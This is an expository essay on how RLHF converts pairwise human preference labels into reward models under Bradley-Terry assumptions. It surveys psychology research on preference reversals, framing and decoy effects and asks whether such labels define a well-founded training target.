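# Constructed, incomplete and context-dependent preferences in AI training from human comparisons

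## From a comparison label to a training target

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems using people's judgments of the systems' outputs. Developers use it for qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a formula, such as clarity, tact or good style. Usually an annotator, someone paid or asked to judge outputs, compares two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The method treats that mark as evidence of a ranking that the annotator already holds. Work in psychology, economics and philosophy gives reasons to doubt that such a ranking always exists. This matters in practice because the marks shape how the system behaves.

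### The path of one click

In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gave two chatbots the same request: "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish". Poem A describes, in tidy rhymed couplets, a fish that expects new joys every day. Poem B is looser, with a joke about three-second memories and a hope of fresh flakes. An annotator reads both and clicks on A. There is no answer key for marking that choice right or wrong, and Lambert observes that developers turn to preferences in such cases.

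The click becomes a comparison label, which records that the annotator judged one of two outputs better. The training data stores it as a triple of the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. Some interfaces collect more detail. An early Anthropic interface had an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so annotators had to lean one way, while the public comparison site Chatbot Arena offered a tie button. But according to Lambert, almost everyone reduces comparisons to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. A reluctant choice then looks the same as an emphatic one, and the triple doesn't record the annotator's hesitation or which poem was on the left.

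Developers next train a reward model on many of these triples. This is a network that takes a prompt and a single answer and returns a numerical score. Training adjusts it until chosen answers tend to score above rejected ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists several advantages of learning the scores separately from the behaviour, including that developers can test the reward model on its own and that the AI system can keep training on material nobody has labelled.

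The language model itself comes last. In the standard sequence, which Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, set out, developers first fine-tune the model on demonstrations of good answers, then fit the reward model, and then use reinforcement learning to raise the scores of the answers that the language model writes. A penalty keeps the model close to where it started. Formally, training looks for the policy $\pi$ (the language model, seen as a rule that gives every possible answer a probability) that maximises

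$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $r$ the score and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model before this step. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model has moved from the old one, and $\beta$ sets the cost of moving. The problem has an exact solution. For any two answers A and B, that solution implies

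$$\frac{\pi^*(A|x)}{\pi^*(B|x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B|x)}\cdot \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,A)-r(x,B)}{\beta}\right).$$

A gap in score therefore multiplies the odds. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to write either goldfish poem, and A scores 1 point higher. The ideal trained model writes A about 2.7 times as often as B with $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as often with $\beta = 0.1$. A small $\beta$ can thus turn a moderate lean among annotators into near-certainty in the system's behaviour, although actual training only approximates this ideal.

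The scores and the order they put on answers are the training target, meaning what the system is trained to satisfy. Some developers train without a separate reward model, for example by using direct preference optimization (DPO), which expresses the score in terms of the language model's own probabilities and trains on the triples directly. DPO makes the same assumption about how scores produce choices, so any problem with that assumption affects it too.

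### From a preference rate to a score

The assumption in question is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance of preferring A to B a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from an equivalent form, in which each item has a hidden positive strength $p$ and A beats B with probability $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ gives the formula above.

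If 73 of 100 labels comparing the two poems favour A, the odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1. The score gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, which here is about 1. A preference rate of 50% corresponds to a gap of 0, and a rate of 88% to a gap of about 2. If all 100 labels favoured A, no finite gap would match that rate.

Developers find the scores by minimising a loss, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes out for $N$ labels as

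$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(r(x_k,\text{chosen}_k)-r(x_k,\text{rejected}_k)\big).$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this is ordinary logistic regression on score differences. The loss on a label is 0.69 if the reward model gives both answers the same score, 0.31 if the chosen answer is ahead by 1, and 1.31 if it is behind by 1. For the 73 labels against 27, the average loss is 0.693 at a gap of 0, 0.583 at a gap of 1 and 0.667 at a gap of 2. The 27 dissenting labels keep the gap from growing further. A real dataset seldom holds 100 labels for one pair, so the network must estimate most gaps from people's judgments of similar answers.

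Different groups of annotators can produce the same 73%. Perhaps 73 people firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B. Perhaps every annotator wavers and would pick A 73 times out of 100. Or perhaps 46 people prefer A and the other 54 have no view and split evenly, which adds 27 clicks to A's total. The fitted gap is about 1 in all three cases. Raheja and Pochhi cite a related result that when annotators differ from one another, pairwise labels alone cannot identify the distribution of their preferences, and rankings of three or more answers are necessary.

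*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows that, under an independence condition on chosen and rejected answers, the fitted score is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency among chosen answers and its frequency among rejected ones. Using this score to infer what annotators want requires further assumptions.

### Four assumptions about the annotator

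Completeness means that, for any two answers, the annotator either prefers one or finds them equally good. An annotator who reads the rhymed poem and the loose one, and can't honestly say that either is better or that they are equally good, does not have complete preferences.

Transitivity means that an annotator who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. An annotator could violate transitivity by preferring the rhymed poem to the loose one for its music, the loose one to a haiku for its humour, and the haiku to the rhymed poem for its brevity. Raheja and Pochhi say that such cycles arise when different attributes dominate different comparisons.

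Procedure invariance requires that equivalent ways of asking for a preference produce the same order. An annotator who picks poem A over poem B should also give A the higher mark when rating each poem alone from 1 to 5. Psychologists have documented violations, which they call preference reversals.

The remaining assumption is that a person's preference between A and B does not depend on the other options shown. For example, adding a third poem that clumsily imitates A should not make A more attractive relative to B.

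The Bradley-Terry formula depends on only two of these, one of which is transitivity. The formula requires a strict numerical version of it, because score gaps add up. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each score gap is 1, so the gap between A and C is 2 and A must beat C 88% of the time. If A beat C only 73% of the time, the preferences would still be transitive in the everyday sense, but they would not fit the formula.

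The requirement also applies to the pooled labels, which can fail it even when each person's labels meet it. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example of three people with transitive preferences. One ranks the answers C, A, B, another B, C, A, and the third A, B, C. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If the dataset holds each person's label on each pair, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score. It therefore predicts an even split on every pair, although every pair has a two-to-one majority.

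The formula also requires preferences to be independent of the other options, because it gives each answer one score per prompt and has no term for the answers shown with it. When only two poems are on the screen, no third poem is there to affect the choice, but A must still have the same score when compared with B as when compared with C. The issue is more direct when people pick from a larger set. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) reports that early work on language models had people choose among four completions.

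The formula can be applied even when annotators' preferences are incomplete, because it needs only a click, and everyone who finishes a task with no tie button has to click on one of the options. Annotators who find two poems equal, annotators who cannot compare them and annotators who disagree about which is better can all produce a 50% rate and a gap of zero between the poems' scores. The reward model's order is complete whatever the annotators think, because it gives each poem a number, and of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal.

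The formula also does not need procedure invariance if all the labels come from one kind of question. It could describe a set of clicks perfectly even if ratings of the same poems gave the opposite order. But if a developer pools clicks and star ratings into one dataset, the formula does need procedure invariance, because a single set of scores then has to fit both.

Reading the scores as a measure of what people want requires assuming completeness and procedure invariance. Lambert and colleagues point out that this reading also presupposes that human preferences exist and that all of them can be quantified and measured. They prefer to treat the reward model as something to optimise against, rather than as an accurate picture of human values. That caution seems right, because a reward model's accuracy at predicting clicks is good evidence about clicks in that interface but cannot alone establish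 anything more.

Lambert's lecture traces the use of a single score to a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1947. The theorem shows that one utility function can represent preferences if they satisfy completeness, transitivity and two requirements on preferences among gambles. Lambert argues that the preferences RLHF collects meet essentially none of these conditions. This objection is too broad when applied to the Bradley-Terry fit, which involves no gambles. It is stronger against the reinforcement learning step, which maximises an average score. Ignoring the penalty, that step treats an even chance of a 0-point or a 2-point answer as exactly as good as a certain 1-point answer, though no annotator in the comparison task has judged such a trade.

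### Human comparisons in 2026

Human comparisons are now one training signal among several. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer and supply the reward without an annotator. The same checks can generate comparison pairs. Lambert describes pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one, or a reply written in lowercase, as instructed, with one that is not. Developers also use AI judges, which compare answers in place of people, and written principles that describe the behaviour they want.

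Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 says the later stages of the model's training aim at the values in a written document, Claude's constitution. It also says the company engages crowd workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Reviewing the system card for Anthropic's November models in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful change in the section on training. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data, instruction-tuning data and reinforcement learning data among the material for post-training.

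These documents show that developers still use human comparisons, but they provide much less information about how much those comparisons count. Anthropic's account of its crowd work doesn't specify their weight, and Lambert lists the balance between human and AI feedback among the field's open questions. The answer probably varies with the task. A test suite can determine whether code runs, but it can't judge which of two goldfish poems is better. An AI judge can compare the poems, but its verdict is recorded as the same kind of triple, and a developer who fits scores to those triples uses the same formula.

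### Two questions, and three senses of "well defined"

Comparison labels may partly reflect the interface that collected them, rather than views that annotators already held. If the same people rank responses differently when clicking than when rating, a reward model trained on their clicks has partly learned the effects of clicking. How much the interface matters is an empirical question, and psychologists had studied versions of it for decades before anyone trained a language model.

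The other, more philosophical question is whether incomplete preferences can define a training target at all. A person's preferences are incomplete if, for some pairs of options, the person neither prefers one nor finds the two equally good. The standard sign is that a small improvement to one option does not make the person prefer it, whereas it would if the two were equally good. Scores cannot represent such a pair, because if A and B have the same score, any increase in A's score puts A ahead.

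Both questions ask whether the training target is well defined, and that phrase has three senses which are easy to run together.

There may be no target because no scoring meets the requirement, as with the three people whose majorities are circular. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that no scalar reward model can perfectly capture a cyclic relation. Training on the three people's labels would still produce scores, because the loss can have a minimum even where the fit is poor. Obtaining a reward model therefore doesn't prove that a target existed.

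A training target may exist without being unique. Bradley-Terry scores are never unique, because *From Approximation to Emergence* proves that adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to one prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. This is harmless, since the constant also cancels in the equation for the trained model's odds. Non-uniqueness matters when the possible targets rank answers differently, which can happen when preferences are incomplete. If annotators leave A and B unranked, a scoring that puts A above B and one that puts B above A may both respect every preference the annotators do have.

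Finally, the target may depend on how people are asked for their preferences. Suppose a developer has clicks on a set of poems and converts ratings of the same poems into pairs. Both datasets fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, but they rank the poems in opposite orders. Each dataset then has a target that is unique up to an additive constant, but the developer still has to choose between the two targets, and neither dataset provides grounds for that choice.

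## Choosing, pricing and rating can produce opposite orders

An annotator who chooses one goldfish poem and then rates the other higher has violated procedure invariance. Psychologists learned to produce such violations reliably with gambles, which are useful because a researcher can state exactly what each one offers, ask about it in different ways and pay people according to their answers. These experiments vary the response mode, the form in which a person gives a judgment, such as a choice, a price or a rating.

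### Safer bets and long shots

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, built pairs of bets with nearly equal expected value (the average gain over many plays). Each pair had a safer bet, with a high chance of a modest win, and a long shot, with a lower chance of a large win. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an expected value of $3.95. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an expected value of $3.94.

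Earlier experiments had led the two psychologists to think that probabilities mostly drive choices, while amounts of money mostly drive prices. They therefore predicted that people would choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. Researchers now call this combination a standard reversal. Someone who judged both bets on a single scale of value would put the higher price on the bet they chose.

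In the first experiment, 173 male students chose a bet from each pair and marked how strongly they preferred it. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Nobody played the bets. Of the 173 students, 127 (73%) reversed every time they had chosen the safer bet, later pricing the long shot higher. 144 students never made the opposite reversal, which was to choose the long shot but price the safer bet higher. Across all answers, students priced the long shot higher 83% of the time after choosing the safer bet, but priced the safer bet higher only 6% of the time after choosing the long shot.

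The students reported that they cared which bet they got. Their average strength of preference was 2.94 on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). Those who chose the safer bet felt about as strongly when they went on to reverse (3.10) as when they did not (3.06).

The second experiment used 49 new pairs of bets and asked for the highest price a person would pay to play each bet. Standard reversals fell to 27% of answers, from 43% in the first experiment, and opposite reversals rose from 3% to 13%. In the first experiment, students selling the long shots had asked for far more than they were worth, $3.56 above expected value on average, whereas buyers in the second offered slightly less than expected value. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different bets, but it suggests that setting a selling price and setting a buying price are different response modes.

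In their third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to rule out carelessness. They ran 14 students individually, explained the task at length and paid out real winnings. To reward honest pricing, they spun a roulette wheel to generate an offer for each bet. If the offer was at least the student's price, the student sold the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise, the student played it. Asking too much risked losing a good offer and asking too little risked selling too cheaply, so students did best by naming what the bet was worth to them. The students judged everything three times, with reminders of their earlier answers. Six of the 14 still reversed at every opportunity, and five did so sometimes. Standard reversals made up 32% of final answers and opposite ones 5%.

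Afterwards the experimenters tried to talk 11 of the students out of their reversals. Six changed their answers after a little persuasion. Three did so only after hearing how someone could exploit them. That person could sell a student the long shot at the student's own high price, take it back in exchange for the safer bet, which the student preferred, buy the safer bet at the student's lower price, and start again. The other two refused to change their answers, insisting that both reflected their true feelings.

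Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment in 1973 in a Las Vegas casino, with gamblers who played for their own money, and found reversals again. When the economists Grether and Plott studied the effect in 1979, they expected stronger incentives and stricter controls to remove or greatly weaken it, but it persisted, according to *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017). *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk* (Kim, Seligman and Kable, 2012) cites later experiments in which people kept reversing their preferences even while the experimenter used their inconsistency to take money from them.

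### Using a sure amount of cash to find the cause

Reversals could arise because people's choices are circular, which would violate transitivity within a single response mode. Or people's choices might form one consistent order and their prices another. Of the two, only circular choices conflict with the Bradley-Terry formula.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman separated these explanations in *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990) by adding a sure amount of cash to each pair of bets. Suppose a person chooses the safer bet over the long shot, but prices the safer bet at $3.80 and the long shot at $5. The researcher picks an amount between those prices, say $4.50, and asks the person to choose between the long shot and the cash, and between the safer bet and the cash. The prices imply that the person will choose the long shot over $4.50, and $4.50 over the safer bet. Comparing the actual choices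 with these predictions shows which explanation fits.

| Long shot or $4.50? | Safer bet or $4.50? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | $4.50 | Choices are circular (intransitive) |
| $4.50 | $4.50 | Price of the long shot is too high to match the choices |
| Long shot | Safer bet | Price of the safer bet is too low to match the choices |
| $4.50 | Safer bet | Both prices are out of line with the choices |

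In the top row, the person prefers the long shot to the cash, the cash to the safer bet and the safer bet to the long shot, so no order fits the choices. In the other rows, the three choices fit an order, but the prices contradict it.

Standard reversals made up 45% of the responses and opposite reversals 4%. The researchers had fixed the cash amounts in advance, so they could diagnose only the reversals in which the cash amount fell between a person's two prices. Of the 620 such reversals, 10% were intransitive and 90% were failures of procedure invariance, mostly because people priced the long shot too high to match their choices.

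If annotators resemble these participants, their choices mostly form a consistent order, and a good Bradley-Terry fit to those choices does not reveal that their ratings would have produced a different order.

### Why a price favours the long shot

The usual explanation is scale compatibility, meaning that an attribute counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer. Prices and payoffs are both in dollars, but a probability has to be converted. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people who name a price start with the amount they could win and adjust downwards, but not by enough. A 99% chance of $4 needs hardly any adjustment, but a 33% chance of $16 needs a large one, so adjusting too little leaves its price too high. One student defended his price by saying it was less than half the possible win, until the experimenter pointed out that his chance of winning was 7 in 36. He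 replied that he had looked at the odds when choosing, but at the points on offer when setting a price.

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic expressed this idea as a formula in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988). For a bet with a chance $p$ of winning an amount $a$, the value is

$$U(p,a)=\log p+\alpha\log a.$$

The number $\alpha$ is the weight on the payoff relative to the probability. It is contingent because it depends on the response mode, and it is higher for pricing than for choosing.

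Take a 97% chance of $4 and a 31% chance of $16. The two bets have the same value when

$$\log 0.97+\alpha\log 4=\log 0.31+\alpha\log 16,$$

which gives $\alpha=\log(0.97/0.31)/\log 4\approx 0.82$. Below that weight the safer bet has the higher value, and above it the long shot does. Someone whose weight stays the same in both tasks will therefore choose and price the bets in the same order. A standard reversal requires a weight below 0.82 when choosing and above 0.82 when pricing.

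The formula also gives each bet a value in dollars. A sure amount $C$ has a probability of 1, so it has the same value as the bet when $C=a\,p^{1/\alpha}$. With a weight of 0.7 in choice, the safer bet is worth $3.83 and the long shot $3.00, so the person picks the safer bet. With a weight of 1 in pricing, they are worth $3.88 and $4.96. The safer bet's value rises by only five cents because its probability is so close to 1, while the long shot's rises by nearly two dollars.

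On its own, the formula only restates the reversal as a change of weight. Its support comes from evidence that people treat payoffs differently when pricing and when choosing. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's second experiment, more people priced the long shot above the safer bet when its prize was larger relative to the safer bet's (a correlation of 0.55 across the 49 pairs). The same ratio had almost no correlation with how many people chose the safer bet (−0.03).

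Kim and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 24 people who made 100 choices and set 100 prices. They compared looks at the same gamble in the same place on the screen, so only the task differed. People looked more at probabilities when choosing and more at amounts when pricing. This shift is in the direction that scale compatibility predicts, but where people look does not prove how they weigh what they see, and it may be an effect of the weighting rather than its cause.

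A more direct test is to change the units of the answer. Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, asked 60 people two kinds of question. In the usual version, people named the amount of cash they would accept in place of a bet. In the other, they named the chance of winning a prize that they would accept in place of a given amount of cash. If matching units cause the distortion, answers in probabilities should agree better with choices, in which probabilities already weigh heavily. Reversals of either kind fell from 48% of cases with cash answers to 27% with probability answers.

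When answering in probabilities, people more often treated a bet as better than one with the same prize and a higher chance of winning it, so they had not become more rational. Collins and James conclude that a response mode that matches choice better is enough to reduce reversals. In annotation, likewise, ratings may agree with clicks only because the same thing distorts both.

### Random error and market experience

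When Kim and colleagues repeated each choice between two gambles, participants made the same choice both times in about 79% of cases. Some reversals must come from this inconsistency, and a sceptic could ask whether all of them do.

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested that idea on their own data. They assumed that a fraction $p$ of answers came from a true preference for the safer bet, that this preference was the same in both tasks, and that people misreported it at one fixed rate when choosing and another when pricing. Under these assumptions, the frequencies of the four combinations of choice and price determine the product $p(1-p)$. That product cannot exceed 0.25, but the three experiments gave values between roughly 0.27 and 0.32, so a true preference combined with random slips of this kind could not have produced the results.

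That test assumes that slips are equally likely for every bet, but people can waver more over some bets than others. Loomes and Pogrebna describe 100 imaginary people who are torn between a safer bet and a long shot. On balance they value both at the same amount of cash, but they are less sure about the long shot. If a researcher offers them a somewhat larger amount of cash, they choose it over the safer bet 93% of the time but choose the long shot over it 27% of the time. If each person answered each question once, their choices would produce 12 or 13 circles in the direction of the standard reversal and only two or three in the other, even though nobody has circular underlying preferences. A lopsided count of one-off answers is therefore weaker evidence of circular preferences than the test suggests.

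To address this, Loomes and Pogrebna repeated the questions. In their second experiment, 184 people chose eight times between a 25% chance of £50 and an 80% chance of £12. They also chose four times between each bet and every whole-pound amount from £4 to £11. Loomes and Pogrebna used these choices to estimate the amount at which each person switched from each bet to cash. The order of these estimates contradicted the person's usual choice between the bets for only 13 people, 12 of them in the standard direction.

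The same people also valued each bet directly, four times, by moving a slider to the amount of cash they considered equivalent. The instructions did not mention buying, selling or prices, and the slider always started at zero. This time 117 people made the standard reversal and one made the opposite reversal. Of the 117, 85 valued the long shot at more than £12, which is more than the safer bet could pay, yet chose the safer bet all eight times. Wavering cannot plausibly explain such consistent choices.

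The design also addresses two concerns that Loomes and Pogrebna raise about the 1990 diagnosis. One is that a single preset cash amount can miss the narrow range in which a person's choices would turn circular. Here, a range of amounts revealed very few circular choices. The other is that the 1990 participants had no financial reason to state exact values, because only the order of their two prices affected which bet they would play. With a payment rule that rewarded exact values, the long shot's average value was £18.32 on the slider and £6.55 when inferred from choices. For the safer bet, the averages were £8.87 and £8.18. On average, then, people stated higher values for both bets than their choices implied, whereas the earlier study had concluded that people underpriced safer bets.

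In the contingent-weighting formula, the average slider value for the safer bet implies a payoff weight of about 0.74, and the average for the long shot implies about 1.38. Although averages over many people are a crude input, the gap is wide enough to suggest that a single pricing weight predicts the direction of the effect correctly but not its size.

The slider answers were consistent with one another, however. People who gave one long shot a high value also tended to give a high value to another (a rank correlation of 0.92). But the correlation between a person's slider value for the long shot and the value inferred from the same person's choices was only 0.17. Each response mode gave its own stable results. Loomes and Pogrebna use choices as their baseline but don't claim that choices reveal the true preference. That seems right, since nothing in the data favours one mode over the other.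 Slovic later concluded more generally that people often construct preferences as they answer.

Collins and James give random choice a larger role. They fitted a model in which people waver between bets but never choose one that is worse in every respect. When people answered in probabilities, the model predicted reversals of either kind in 33% of cases, and 27% were observed. When people answered in money, it predicted about 20% in each direction, but 45% of cases were standard reversals and 3% were opposite ones. Wavering can therefore account for many of the reversals that remain when the units match, but not for the lopsided pattern when people answer in money.

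Market experience is more likely to remove the effect. In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1996) had people bid, with immediate feedback, in an auction where the second-best bid set the price. Reversals appeared in the first round, but by the fifth, bids generally agreed with choices, and standard reversals were no longer more common than opposite ones. When people set prices without competing bidders, the first-round results were similar to the auction's but the fifth-round results differed, so repetition alone was not enough.

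Annotators' conditions are much closer to those of the individual task. They judge one item after another, with no rival bids and usually no sign of what a judgment will lead to. An auction also gives people a reason to make their prices consistent, and it is hard to see what would give annotators a similar reason when they rate a poem. The gambling results therefore apply less to traders with market experience, but this gives little reassurance about comparison labels.

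### Ratings and pairwise choices of chatbot answers

Annotators rarely put prices on what they judge, but developers do collect both ratings and pairwise choices. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared the two, using answers that a small language model, Alpaca-7B, had written to a wide range of instructions. For 500 pairs of answers, crowd workers either picked the better one or marked the two as equal. Other workers rated the same 1,000 answers one at a time, from 1 to 7. The researchers combined three workers' judgments of each pair and each answer, used the ratings to order the answers, and compared that order with the pairwise judgments.

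The paper reports that the two methods disagreed in about 60% of cases. Its text gives 58% for people and 59.4% for an AI annotator, but its detailed results reverse these figures. Either figure needs explanation because most of the disagreements involve a tie.

| Human verdicts from ratings and from pairwise choice | Share of 500 pairs |
|---|---|
| Same verdict, including ties in both | 40.6% |
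| A tie in one, a preference in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite preferences | 14.2% |

Only the bottom row contains strict reversals like those in the gambling experiments. A tie in one method and a preference in the other is much weaker evidence, because two answers can both earn a 6 on a seven-point scale even if one is slightly better. People rated around 80% of the answers above 4, so ties were bound to be common.

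With three possible verdicts, two unrelated methods would still agree fairly often by chance. Ratings gave a tie in 40.8% of pairs and pairwise choice in 30.9%, so unrelated verdicts would both be ties in about 12.6% of pairs. Adding the corresponding figures for the two possible preferences brings chance agreement to 33%. The observed agreement of 40.6% is not much higher. Where both methods expressed a preference, they conflicted in 34% of pairs, compared with the 50% that unrelated verdicts would produce.

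This may reflect differences between people rather than a strong effect of the response mode. Bansal and colleagues used 13 workers for the ratings and a different 13 for the pairwise choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic found students contradicting their own answers, but this study compared two groups, and people disagree about chatbot answers even when they all use the same method. The paper reports that a fourth worker's pairwise choice had 62.7% agreement with the majority of three others, counting half credit when only one side called a tie. Applying the same scoring rule to the comparison of ratings with pairwise choices gives almost the same figure, 63.1%.

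Much of the reported disagreement could therefore be ordinary disagreement among annotators. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because one compares a single worker with a group and the other compares two groups. Combining several people's answers should cancel some of the noise, so if the response mode made no difference, the groups should agree more than they do. The response mode probably has some effect, but the human data cannot show how large it is.

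The AI annotator, GPT-3.5-Turbo, gave both ratings and choices. Across 42,000 pairs, the two disagreed 58% of the time, but only about 9% of pairs were strict reversals. The researchers showed it each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its choice flipped, which added to the mismatches. In a smaller test, GPT-4's ratings and choices disagreed 50% of the time. These results show that a single AI annotator can produce conflicting orders, but not whether a single person would.

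The study also found no mechanism as clear as scale compatibility. Pairs on which the two methods conflicted had closer ratings than pairs on which they agreed, so the conflicts were concentrated among answers of similar quality. The researchers suggest that people attend to different qualities in the two tasks. But the abstract describes annotators who rewarded dense answers in ratings and accuracy in pairwise choices, while in an example in the text, pairwise judges favoured a dense answer that raters marked down. When annotators gave numerical ratings to both answers of a pair side by side, the resulting order disagreed with the separate ratings in 58% of cases. Both methods used numbers, so the response format can't be the whole explanation, and seeing the other answer may matter too.

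A test as convincing as Loomes and Pogrebna's would have the same annotators rate and compare the same answers several times each. Repeating the tasks would show how much each annotator's ratings vary, and how much their comparisons do. Any disagreement between ratings and comparisons beyond that variation would count as a reversal.

Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its pairwise choices. For the second, they dropped ties and used the Bradley-Terry loss. Alpaca generated 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and the researchers selected the answer that each reward model scored highest. People then compared the selected answers with those of an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003, using both ratings and pairwise choices.

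When people judged by pairwise choice, Alpaca's unselected answers won 33.9% of the time. Selecting answers with the ratings-trained model raised this to 39.2%, and selecting them with the choice-trained model raised it to 45.1%. When people judged by ratings, the ratings-trained model produced the larger gain, 5 points against 4.3 for the choice-trained model. The pattern was similar when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge. It also appeared when the researchers converted the ratings into pairs for training, so the different loss functions are unlikely to be the cause.

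The reversal could be due to chance, because a win rate measured on 553 instructions has a standard error of up to about 2 percentage points and the lead was only 0.7 points. There is better evidence that the choice-trained model's lead of about 6 points under pairwise evaluation disappeared under ratings. A developer who evaluated only by pairwise choice would have had a reason to release the choice-trained model, while one who used only ratings would have had no good reason to prefer either model.

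## Wording, order and the other options on offer

Even if a developer avoids conflicts between clicks and ratings by collecting only clicks, those clicks can still depend on how the options are described, what else is on the screen, and whether people see an option alone or beside a rival. Psychologists established these effects in studies of medical decisions, gambles and consumer goods. Researchers have looked for only some of them in people who judge AI output.

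### Two descriptions of one outcome

A framing effect is a change of preference caused by describing the same options differently. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave students a problem about a disease that would kill 600 people. In one version, 152 students chose between a safe programme that would save 200 people and a risky one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the safe programme. In the other version, 155 students read that 400 people would die under the safe programme, while the risky one offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% chose the safe programme.

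Saving 200 of 600 people and losing 400 of them are the same outcome. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further unit matters less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the size of a gain or loss in value grows with the square root of the number of lives. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 8.2. If the outcomes are counted as deaths, a certain loss of 400 is worth −20 and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 is worth −16.3, so the gamble looks better. Different students answered the two versions, so the experiment shows that wording changed which option most students chose, but not how many individuals would switch if they answered both.

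Framing can also lead people to choose options they would reject if they saw their choices combined. Another 150 people made two decisions at once. Most (84%) took a sure $240 over a 25% chance of $1,000, and most (87%) preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Together, the two popular options give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The other two give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so the gain is larger and the loss smaller, yet only 3% of people chose both. When the researchers showed 86 other people the combined gambles, all 86 chose the better one.

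The idea of a framing effect is harder to apply to chatbot answers. A health programme exists apart from its description, but an annotator comparing chatbot answers is judging the words themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) mentions the contrast between a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate. If two answers about an operation differ only in that phrase, an annotator may reasonably prefer one because of how a frightened patient would read it. A closer parallel to the disease problem is changing the annotator's instructions while keeping both answers the same.

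### Adding an option that hardly anyone chooses

A context effect is a change of preference between two options caused by what else people see with them. In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982), 153 business students chose among cars, beers, televisions and other products, each with two attributes. For example, one beer was 80 cents cheaper and another scored 20 points higher on quality. One possible decoy was a third beer that cost the same as the cheaper one but scored 10 points lower on quality. The cheaper beer dominates this decoy, meaning that it is at least as good in every respect and better in one. The more expensive beer does not, because it costs more.

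The students almost never chose the decoys, but the decoys drew choices towards the options that dominated them, which is known as the attraction effect. Car A's share was 44% without a decoy and 66% with one. The effect was much weaker when 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys. The favoured option's share was 53% without the decoys, compared with 56% with them. Huber and colleagues suggest that many students repeated their earlier answers.

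Fixed scores for each option can't produce this pattern. The natural extension of the Bradley-Terry formula to three options makes each option's share proportional to $e^{r}$, so the ratio of A's share to B's stays the same whatever else is on offer. If A has 44% and B has 56% before a decoy is added, and the decoy takes 2%, A should fall to about 43%. Letting the scores vary between people, or from one moment to the next, doesn't solve the problem. Anyone who scores A highest of three options also scores it above B, and would have chosen it from the pair. As long as the scores don't depend on the other options, adding an option can lower A's share but never raise it.

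The compromise effect breaks the same rule. Most people choose a good toaster for $20 over a somewhat better one for $30. If the seller adds a marginally better toaster for $50, many people switch to the $30 toaster, which is now in the middle.

Tversky and Simonson proposed a model of both effects in 1993, in *Context-Dependent Preferences*. The value of an option is the sum of two parts. One is a weighted total of its attributes, with weights that depend on the background, such as options the person met earlier. The other depends on how the option compares with each rival now on offer. In simplified form, for an option $x$ in a set $S$,

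$$V(x,S)=\sum_i w_i x_i+\theta\sum_{y\in S,\,y\neq x}\frac{\text{advantages of }x\text{ over }y}{\text{advantages}+\text{disadvantages}}.$$

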